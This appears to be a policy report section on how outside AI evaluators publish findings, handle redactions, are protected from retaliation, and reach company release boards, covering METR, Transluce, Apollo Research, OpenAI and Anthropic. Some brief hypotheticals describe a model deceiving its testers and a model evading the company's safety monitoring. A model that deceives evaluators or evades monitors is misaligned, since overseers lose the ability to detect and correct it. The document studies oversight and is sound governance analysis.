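A developer's staff can often spot mistakes that an outsider would miss. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR made small edits after reading the companies' comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

The same check is more dangerous when the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, because a dispute about facts can become a dispute about emphasis. Suppose a report states that a monitor missed 30 of 100 attacks. The developer may call this misleading unless the report first explains that the monitor is one of several safeguards. Both statements may be true, but an evaluator that wants its report published will be tempted to start with the reassuring one. Publishing the developer's objections separately, in its own words, would avoid this. OpenAI did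 something similar with outside advice on testing its open-weight model gpt-oss, recording which recommendations it adopted and explaining why it rejected the others.

A developer can also delay a finding until it no longer matters by reviewing it slowly. If publication requires written approval, an evaluator who gets no reply cannot publish. Even if no one decides to suppress a report, a six-week legal review may delay it until after the launch it was meant to inform.

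Under automatic publication, evaluators may treat a developer's failure to respond as consent to publish. The developer might have 14 days to request redactions and another 14 to settle any dispute over them. The report would appear on day 28, with any passages still in dispute hidden. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, uses a similar rule. It normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the flaw is still there. AI evaluators would need an exception for findings that would let readers carry out a serious attack, but the developer should not be the only one to decide when it applies.

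Some of the contract terms that OpenAI published let confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets. Disclosure at that point may be useful for historical research, but a developer could have replaced the model several times by then.

### Bans on whole subjects

Transluce has editorial control over the report on its OpenAI pilot, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will work with at least one such model. If they found that this model deceives the people testing it, they could tell OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee, but not the public.

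Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, a model's outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released the model to the general public by the proposed publication date. An evaluator could therefore seek approval to publish its results only after OpenAI released the model. In the worst case, OpenAI might hold a model back because it was too dangerous, go on using it internally, and keep an evaluator's evidence of the danger secret.

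Publishing results on an unreleased model can reveal what a company is about to launch, and an early snapshot may have faults that further training will remove. A delay would address both of these legitimate concerns better than a ban. The evaluator could publish when the company releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first. If an exact score would reveal too much, the report could describe the behaviour without it.

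### Plans published in advance

Readers can spot a missing result more easily if they know which tests the evaluator planned to run. Suppose an evaluator tests ten safeguards, three fail, and the developer removes those three from the report. Readers then see only seven safeguards, all of which worked. If the evaluator had published a list of all ten beforehand, readers would know that three results were missing and could ask why.

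Evidence from medicine suggests that registering plans in advance may also change the results that get reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years too, including the standard treatments used for comparison, but researchers will find it much harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards if they have already declared one publicly.

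An embedded evaluator cannot plan all its work in advance, because part of that work is following up on what it finds. It could still publish its main questions and planned tests, then record any later changes and the reasons for them. Transluce published the subject and terms of its assessment before the work began. This lets readers check whether the final report covers what was promised, but not whether an individual test is missing.

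### Saying what is missing

Disclosure of limits is an evaluator's right to say publicly what the developer refused or redacted and how that affected the conclusions. Apollo Research calls this meta-transparency. In one of the contract excerpts OpenAI published, the terms of the agreement are confidential. An evaluator bound by such a clause may be unable to explain why its report has gaps. OpenAI eased that problem by publishing the excerpts, but a right to disclose limits in each contract would be more reliable than occasional openness by the company.

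Evaluators can tell readers roughly what has been redacted without revealing secrets. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato of METR explained that they covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

Many disclosure rules apply only above a threshold of importance. Transluce may say whether OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that several interesting details had been removed without a note. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to judge that a redaction falls below the threshold. A numbered list of every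 redaction, with its length and the reason for it, would leave less to the evaluator's judgement.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced some of its choices. It had contested relatively few redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it had left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and cutting weak claims is a normal part of editing. Still, METR came close to admitting that it had softened its criticism, which outsiders can rarely observe. Readers cannot tell whether it would have cut an equally weak claim that flattered a company.

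### An unredacted copy

A third body that receives the full report can judge redactions better than readers can. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those on internal-only models, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can compare the full report with the published one and see whether OpenAI removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so an outside body such as a government institute would give the public more assurance.

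That body could state whether the redactions met the agreed grounds and whether the public version gave a fair impression of the whole, without publishing the hidden evidence. Even this short statement would help readers who otherwise have to rely on the word of the evaluator and the developer.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

The terms have generally moved away from company approval and towards narrower controls, although some of those controls still hide a lot.

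| Agreement | Developer's main power | Evaluator's main protection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts with assessors, published November 2025 | Written approval before publication | A right to use the work for research and academic publication, subject to that approval |
| METR with four companies, early 2026 | Redaction of a company's own non-public information, and silent exit | No company approval of the public report |
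| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October 2026 | Veto, and redaction of any part | METR could tell readers about the veto |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Disclosure of whether important findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, announced 15 October 2026 | Redaction in narrow categories | No veto |
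| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Control over attestations | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Redaction requests, and a ban on results about internal-only models | Editorial control, and a full copy for the committee |

OpenAI has the right to "request" redactions from Transluce, but Transluce may have less freedom to refuse than that word suggests. Disputes over redactions follow the same route through OpenAI as disputes over access, and Transluce expects that redactions could limit the evidence it can share.

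### METR's reports of 5 November 2026

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is so far the best test of how redaction affects a report. According to Brinsa's commentary on the findings, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

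Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

Much of the evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By METR's main calculation, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The published scores alone don't settle how much progress sped up, so METR's confidence in its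 estimate rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The analysis of bottlenecks, which might show whether the acceleration can continue, was among the missing material, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

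METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". As intended, the disclosure made clear that the public evidence was incomplete, but outside scientists still could not judge whether METR had interpreted the hidden evidence well.

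Anthropic let METR use the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz observed that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump in ability with no other change in the rate of progress. With the unreleased models included, that explanation no longer worked, and the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could not have published those results under the rule that Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

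### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

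In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

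A value of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's estimates. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. A reader in August could reasonably have thought the factor was well below the threshold, while people with the private report knew that the company might already have crossed it.

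Anthropic has a partial defence, because the 1.97 came from a single indicator and the company believed that its overall estimate was probably too high. But it could have published its doubt along with the estimate. Writing "probably just below 2, and possibly above it" would have revealed almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but the 1.97 figure still became public, which counts in the company's favour. However, it came out almost three months after METR's access began. In the same week, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

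### How the November redactions fit the October promise

In October, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports and could redact only narrow categories of information from them. Three weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had been able to redact any non-public information from the assessment. The rule METR described is broader, since much non-public information would fall outside narrow categories.

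The most likely explanation is that the November assessment followed earlier terms. METR's access began two months before the announcement and ended two weeks after it. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review between the announcement and the assessment, and wrote that they had started under the old arrangement and expected different terms in future. The November work may have followed an arrangement between the two, with a broad right to redact but a firm right to disclose that redactions had been made.

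The new terms might not have changed the result much. Anthropic gave computing and training information as examples of what it keeps private for commercial reasons, and an assessment of how fast a company improves its models relies heavily on that information. The same category can cover little of the evidence in a report about a model's honesty but most of the evidence in a report about research speed.

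METR's next report from inside Anthropic will be a better test of whether the redaction categories are narrow in practice, provided that METR lists the ground for each redaction. It would also help if the report stated which contract applied, because a reader of the October announcement could easily assume that its terms already governed the November assessment.

### Secrecy and open evidence

Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic benefits from keeping these details from competitors, and the public may benefit too if publishing a faster way to train models would intensify a race that many people already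 consider too fast.

Security is another reason to limit what evaluators publish. A full description of a monitoring system's blind spots would help a thief or a malicious employee, and perhaps a model that came across the report. Agreeing to secrecy can also help an evaluator persuade a company to open its files. An evaluator that sees 100 documents and can publish 10 may reach a sounder conclusion than one that sees 15 and can publish them all, although its readers have to trust it more. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

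Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She says nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' safety claims are often too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove, so she thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying them and more producing concrete evidence. If METR published its evidence, outsiders would still have to trust it not to lie, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

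Cotra expects open evidence to help companies learn from one another, because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read one another's public reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but find too little detail to use. Open evidence would also bring in scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress than the companies' employees would. It would also let other experts judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

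Cotra accepts that limited capacity and intellectual property restrict what evaluators can publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could still interpret the events about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment were in a much worse position because much of the best evidence was missing.

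Much of the disagreement depends on what competitors could learn from the evidence. A better way to detect deception would be worth copying, and a company that hid it for commercial advantage would be hard to defend. The company would have a stronger case for hiding a way to make training faster. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for an assessment of research speed than it would be for Transluce's review of alignment tests, although OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information of either kind.

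Governments would also need the evidence about how fast development is moving to decide whether it should slow down. Often they could use this evidence without learning the method behind it. Readers could see from the 1.97 figure how close one of Anthropic's indicators was to the threshold, but not how the company got there. An evaluator could publish more such ratios and ranges, along with a date when each remaining redaction will lapse unless the developer can still justify it.

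## Protecting evaluators and the employees who talk to them

Even when an evaluator has the right to publish a critical report, the developer can retaliate by ending the evaluator's access, closing its accounts or suing it. Employees who talk to evaluators risk their jobs. For protection, evaluators rely mostly on contracts and companies' promises, while employees rely on company policies and whistleblower law, which forbids employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing.

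### Ending access early

The most direct protection for an evaluator is access for a fixed term that the developer can end only for causes listed in the contract. These might include stealing data, hiding a conflict of interest, or breaking a security rule and not fixing the breach. OpenAI's pilots have fixed terms, but Transluce's summary of its agreement doesn't list any grounds on which OpenAI could end the six-week term early. It explains only how a disagreement moves up through the company.

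A list of causes for ending an assessment protects the evaluator only if the wording is narrow. "Breach of confidentiality" could cover someone who mentioned one team's project to a researcher on another team. A better clause would let the developer exclude the person responsible but require it to accept a replacement, so that one careless remark would not end the assessment.

The evaluator also needs notice and a chance to appeal. A developer that suspects theft can reasonably want to cut off access at once, but a 30-day suspension would take up most of the 42 days in Transluce's pilot. The contract could restore any lost days if the suspicion proved unfounded. Someone outside the company should hear the appeal, because an executive who wanted the evaluator gone could otherwise influence the result.

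*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a dispute. Frequent reports would give evaluators some protection against termination. For example, an evaluator that lost its access in May would already have published a report in March, and readers could see how soon the termination followed.

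A developer can also keep the contract in place for the agreed term but reduce the evaluator's access, as Apollo Research accuses OpenAI of doing. To prevent this, the contract would have to list the models, records and staff available to the evaluator, and treat a large cut to that list as a termination.

### Why a refusal to renew is harder to police

A developer can let an evaluator's contract expire without doing or explaining anything, whereas a termination has a date and, under a good contract, a stated reason that an outsider can compare with the permitted causes. The developer may have dropped the evaluator because of a harsh report, or because its priorities changed, its staff had no time to supervise visitors, or another group had better skills. It can also offer a renewal on terms so poor that the evaluator declines.

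Even if developers strongly preferred favourable reports, this would be hard to prove from the record. In the earlier illustration, developers renewed access 90% of the time after a favourable report and 60% of the time after an unfavourable one. If ten evaluators gave favourable reports and ten gave unfavourable ones, nine of the first group and six of the second would keep their access. If the findings made no difference and fifteen of the twenty kept their access at random, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 15% of the time. A preference would be even harder to prove at OpenAI, which has only four assessors, all with different tasks.

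Financial auditing offers a partial solution. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days, whichever side ended the relationship. It must also disclose recent disagreements over accounting, and the auditor files a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI evaluators would require a developer that drops an evaluator to give a reason, which the evaluator could dispute, though the developer would still be free not to renew the contract.

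A developer could also decide on renewal before it knows the findings. OpenAI could have decided whether to continue in the second month of Apollo Research's four-month engagement, well before a final report. The decision would not be completely blind, since a developer hosting an embedded evaluator usually has some idea of how the work is going.

### Safe harbour for testing public models

Researchers who test public models without a contract accept a service's terms when they open an account, and those terms often forbid the attacks that red teaming requires. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen in the winter of 2023–24, when he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that its image generator would produce near-copies of film stills.

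*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

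After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The paper still found the promise's scope ambiguous. In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who tried to extract the hidden reasoning of its o1 model that they could lose access. One of those users managed a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI models.

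Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for their tests or publications after a model's launch. The promise covers only evaluators who meet conditions such as not disrupting the service, not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

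These promises do not bind customers, copyright owners or prosecutors, and the company makes the first judgement about whether a researcher acted in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research, but testing a model for racial bias or copied film stills is not obviously security research. Embedded evaluators gain least because they have signed confidentiality agreements, and a promise about testing public models would probably not stop a developer from suing them for breaching those agreements.

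### Indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. Such a promise matters to a small nonprofit because even a weak lawsuit can ruin it. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following March and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had been defending itself for almost eight months.

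A developer could indemnify an evaluator against claims by outsiders, such as a customer whose private conversations the evaluator had read while checking the company's monitoring. The indemnity would not normally cover a claim by the developer itself, so the evaluator would also need the developer to promise not to sue. Indemnities often exclude negligence and breach of contract, which are the accusations an evaluator is most likely to face. A developer that pays for the defence may also control it, and could settle a case by agreeing that the evaluator will withdraw a finding.

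Transluce's summary does not mention legal costs. Insurance bought through an industry fund would be safer for the evaluator than an indemnity from the developer, because the evaluator would not need the developer's help when the two were most likely to be in dispute.

### Reporting a serious danger

An evaluator may find a danger too serious to leave to the developer. If the evaluator had a right to tell a regulator without first asking the developer, it could act on the finding without making the evidence public.

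American law gives financial auditors a similar protection. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act must report it to the company's board if management does not deal with it. If the board also fails to act, the company has one business day to inform the SEC. If the company does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, and nobody can bring a private lawsuit over the report's contents. Because the law requires the auditor to report, it cannot easily be accused of disloyalty for doing so.

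AI evaluators have less to rely on. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical AI safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so an evaluator can file one, although the right to file does not cancel a confidentiality agreement. Federal trade secrets law protects individuals, including contractors, who reveal a secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but a dangerous model may not violate any law. The contract should therefore name the agencies an evaluator may contact and define the danger that justifies contacting them. A developer could still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator that had used this right.

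### The OpenAI dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, and was METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research and also took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

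METR published its report on the break-in in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers. The news was public by 2 October, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and the company replied publicly the next morning.

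OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but did not explain what each researcher had done.

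Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no more details. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a separate account for each of them:

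- **Korbak** had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood. The investigation had no precedent, and the company was still working out its rules while it went on.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had consulted his managers, board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
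- **Wang** had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

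The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say they were still being written. Both could be partly right, because a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear even if nobody has settled what an employee may tell an evaluator during an emergency investigation. A company can fairly dismiss someone who sends secrets to an outsider without permission, even a trustworthy one. But METR was in the building at OpenAI's invitation, and Korbak's job was to answer its questions, so OpenAI's case against him depends on what it had allowed him to share.

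OpenAI has not published the policies it relied on, the information at issue or the findings of its investigation. It is therefore not known whether Korbak told METR anything he was not allowed to, whether OpenAI objected to the content or only to the channel he used, or whether the three cases had much in common. By the researchers' own account, Wang's case involved a mailbox and no evaluator.

An earlier case has some similarities. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had removed what he considered sensitive from a document about safety measures, then sent it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure.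 In both cases the employee thought he had made a document safe to share, and the company seems to have thought he had no authority to decide that.

### The chilling effect

The letter's main argument does not depend on the dismissals being unfair. If employees think they can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they will avoid anything that might be judged a violation. An engineer talking to an evaluator will then answer the exact question and not mention that a different log would be more interesting.

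The evidence that this has happened at OpenAI is thin. It comes from three people who had just lost their jobs there, and nobody has published a survey of the employees who remain. Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI named in November.

They had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The lists of pre-approved employees in Apollo Research's pilot partly do this, because an engineer on the list knows that the conversation is allowed. However, the lists also give all other employees a clear reason not to talk to evaluators.

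### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January, nine months before the dismissals. It prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules. They can report concerns through a 24-hour anonymous line or to government bodies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in such protected reports.

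*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. The policy had grown from 3 pages to 13 and at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Safety concerns now have their own category and review route. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days and, in cases of retaliation or harassment, check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

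AIWI also found that the policy gives employees no way to appeal an outcome and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It found, too, that the policy's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require, since American employment contracts usually let a company dismiss people at will.

AIWI cites a finding by Kohn and colleagues that people who had reported internally brought more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI takes this as a sign that internal reporting may be risky. But most employees probably tell a manager before they tell anyone else, so the figure alone cannot show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones.

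The policy would do little for someone in Korbak's position, even if OpenAI followed it perfectly, because it protects employees who raise concerns. Korbak was explaining OpenAI's systems to an evaluator as part of his ordinary work, which is mostly the kind of help evaluators need from employees. OpenAI's announcement of the policy also does not list evaluators among the outsiders employees may approach.

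### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for this situation. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees are protected even if their report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it.

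SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a sales engineer who noticed a safety problem might not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, although California courts sometimes treat people as employees even when a company calls them contractors. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

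SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague who belongs to the protected group and has the power to investigate. METR is none of these. SB 53 would therefore protect an OpenAI engineer who told the attorney general that a model was about to cause a disaster, but not one who told METR.

The European Union's rules are broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including self-employed people, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers, so it probably covers outside evaluators. Its examples of retaliation include cancelling a contract for services early and failing to renew a temporary employment contract. They do not include failing to renew a contract for services,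 which is what an evaluator has most reason to fear. The list is not exhaustive, but even the EU's rules are less clear about non-renewal than about early termination.

European whistleblowers can go to the public if authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A confidential talk with an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. But the directive lets a company have an outside party run its internal reporting channel. If a developer gave that task to its evaluator, telling the evaluator would count as an internal report. Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where they would have difficulty relying on European law.

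The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken. In January 2026, AIWI noted that Congress had not enacted it. It is unclear whether its definition of a contractor would include an evaluator like METR that takes no payment.

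| Rule | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Does telling an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in California | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, and some managers and colleagues | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, probably including evaluators | The company's own channel, authorities and sometimes the public | Only if the evaluator runs the company's channel |
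| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Federal authorities, Congress, and some people in the company | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's policy | Employees; the 2024 version also covered contractors | Company channels and government agencies | OpenAI's announcement does not list evaluators |

Federal law forbids banks from firing an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a possible violation of law, so a trader has some legal protection when speaking to an on-site examiner. But a researcher at an AI company who speaks to an embedded evaluator depends on the employer's goodwill.

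### Protecting sources without a new law

A developer could close much of this gap by contract. It could give all employees written permission to discuss safety with its embedded evaluators, except for a short list of excluded subjects such as customers' data and the details of unreleased products. Its agreement with the evaluator could forbid retaliation against employees for those conversations and let them enforce that clause in court. An employee who discussed an excluded subject by mistake would get a warning the first time.

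Evaluators would also have to avoid exposing their sources. If only three engineers know that a monitor was off for a weekend, an evaluator that asks the company to confirm it reveals that the source is probably one of those three. The evaluator could instead request the monitor's logs for the whole quarter, or include the question in a long list of others.

In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a formal, anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. An embedded evaluator could be that organisation, since it would understand the concerns and could check them against internal records. But it would also receive complaints about pay and bad managers, and a team of six with a four-month deadline would need someone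 else to sort them.

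## Release boards and how findings reach them

An evaluator or employee who finds something alarming needs someone inside the company who can act on it. The effect of a finding depends on who reads it, how soon, and what that person can do. A release board is a body with a defined role in the release decision. Some boards only advise, while others can stop a launch.

### From the evaluator's draft to the chief executive

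Suppose an evaluator discovers, nine days before a launch, that a model can get around the company's monitoring. The evaluator first tells its contact at the company, who asks the engineers responsible for the monitor about the finding. They may dispute the result or start on a fix. A safety team then writes up the finding for the release board, along with the company's own test results. The board makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or another senior manager decides. The directors may hear about the finding before the launch, after it or never.

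An evaluator's findings get shorter at almost every step. A twenty-page evaluation may become a paragraph in the safety team's report and a line in the chief executive's briefing. If three people summarise it in turn, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the most important sentence, it reaches the last reader only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which can happen even if nobody tries to hide it.

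In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards and other oversight bodies. As an easy first step, the evaluator could write a one-page summary that the company must attach, unchanged, to every internal briefing on the release.

GovAI recommends that each developer make one senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing evaluators' findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors or a similar body, and the most serious would eventually go to a government. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and its plan for adopting them, then report on its progress. Naming one person helps because a finding that concerns several teams can otherwise be handled by none of them. But that person could also fail to act on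 a finding or pass it on, so the evaluator needs the right to report it to someone more senior.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that a review of test methods is most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests. An evaluator who thinks a test is badly designed should therefore tell the testers at once. The board needs to hear the objection only if the testers ran the test anyway and the case for release relies on the result.

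### OpenAI's committees

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a report on what a new model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on its safeguards. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

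OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot hold up a launch. Leadership can decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants to stay is in much the same position as an evaluator hoping for renewed access. The chair, whom leadership also appoints, makes any final decisions the group needs, so one person chosen by the chief executive can determine the group's advice to the chief executive.

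OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware under which the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

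On paper, the committee can veto a release. After the restructuring, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director not on the operating company's board. That November, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality, so the public does not know whether it is willing to use its veto.

Outside findings have no guaranteed place in this procedure. OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent expert opinion to add to the evidence it reviews, but it has no duty to answer an unfavourable finding. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it could do so without mentioning an evaluator's objection. In its account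 of external testing, OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it conducts under the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, is no firmer about outside input, which OpenAI "may" seek to help the Safety Advisory Group. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for the purposes of European law, but OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on deployment.

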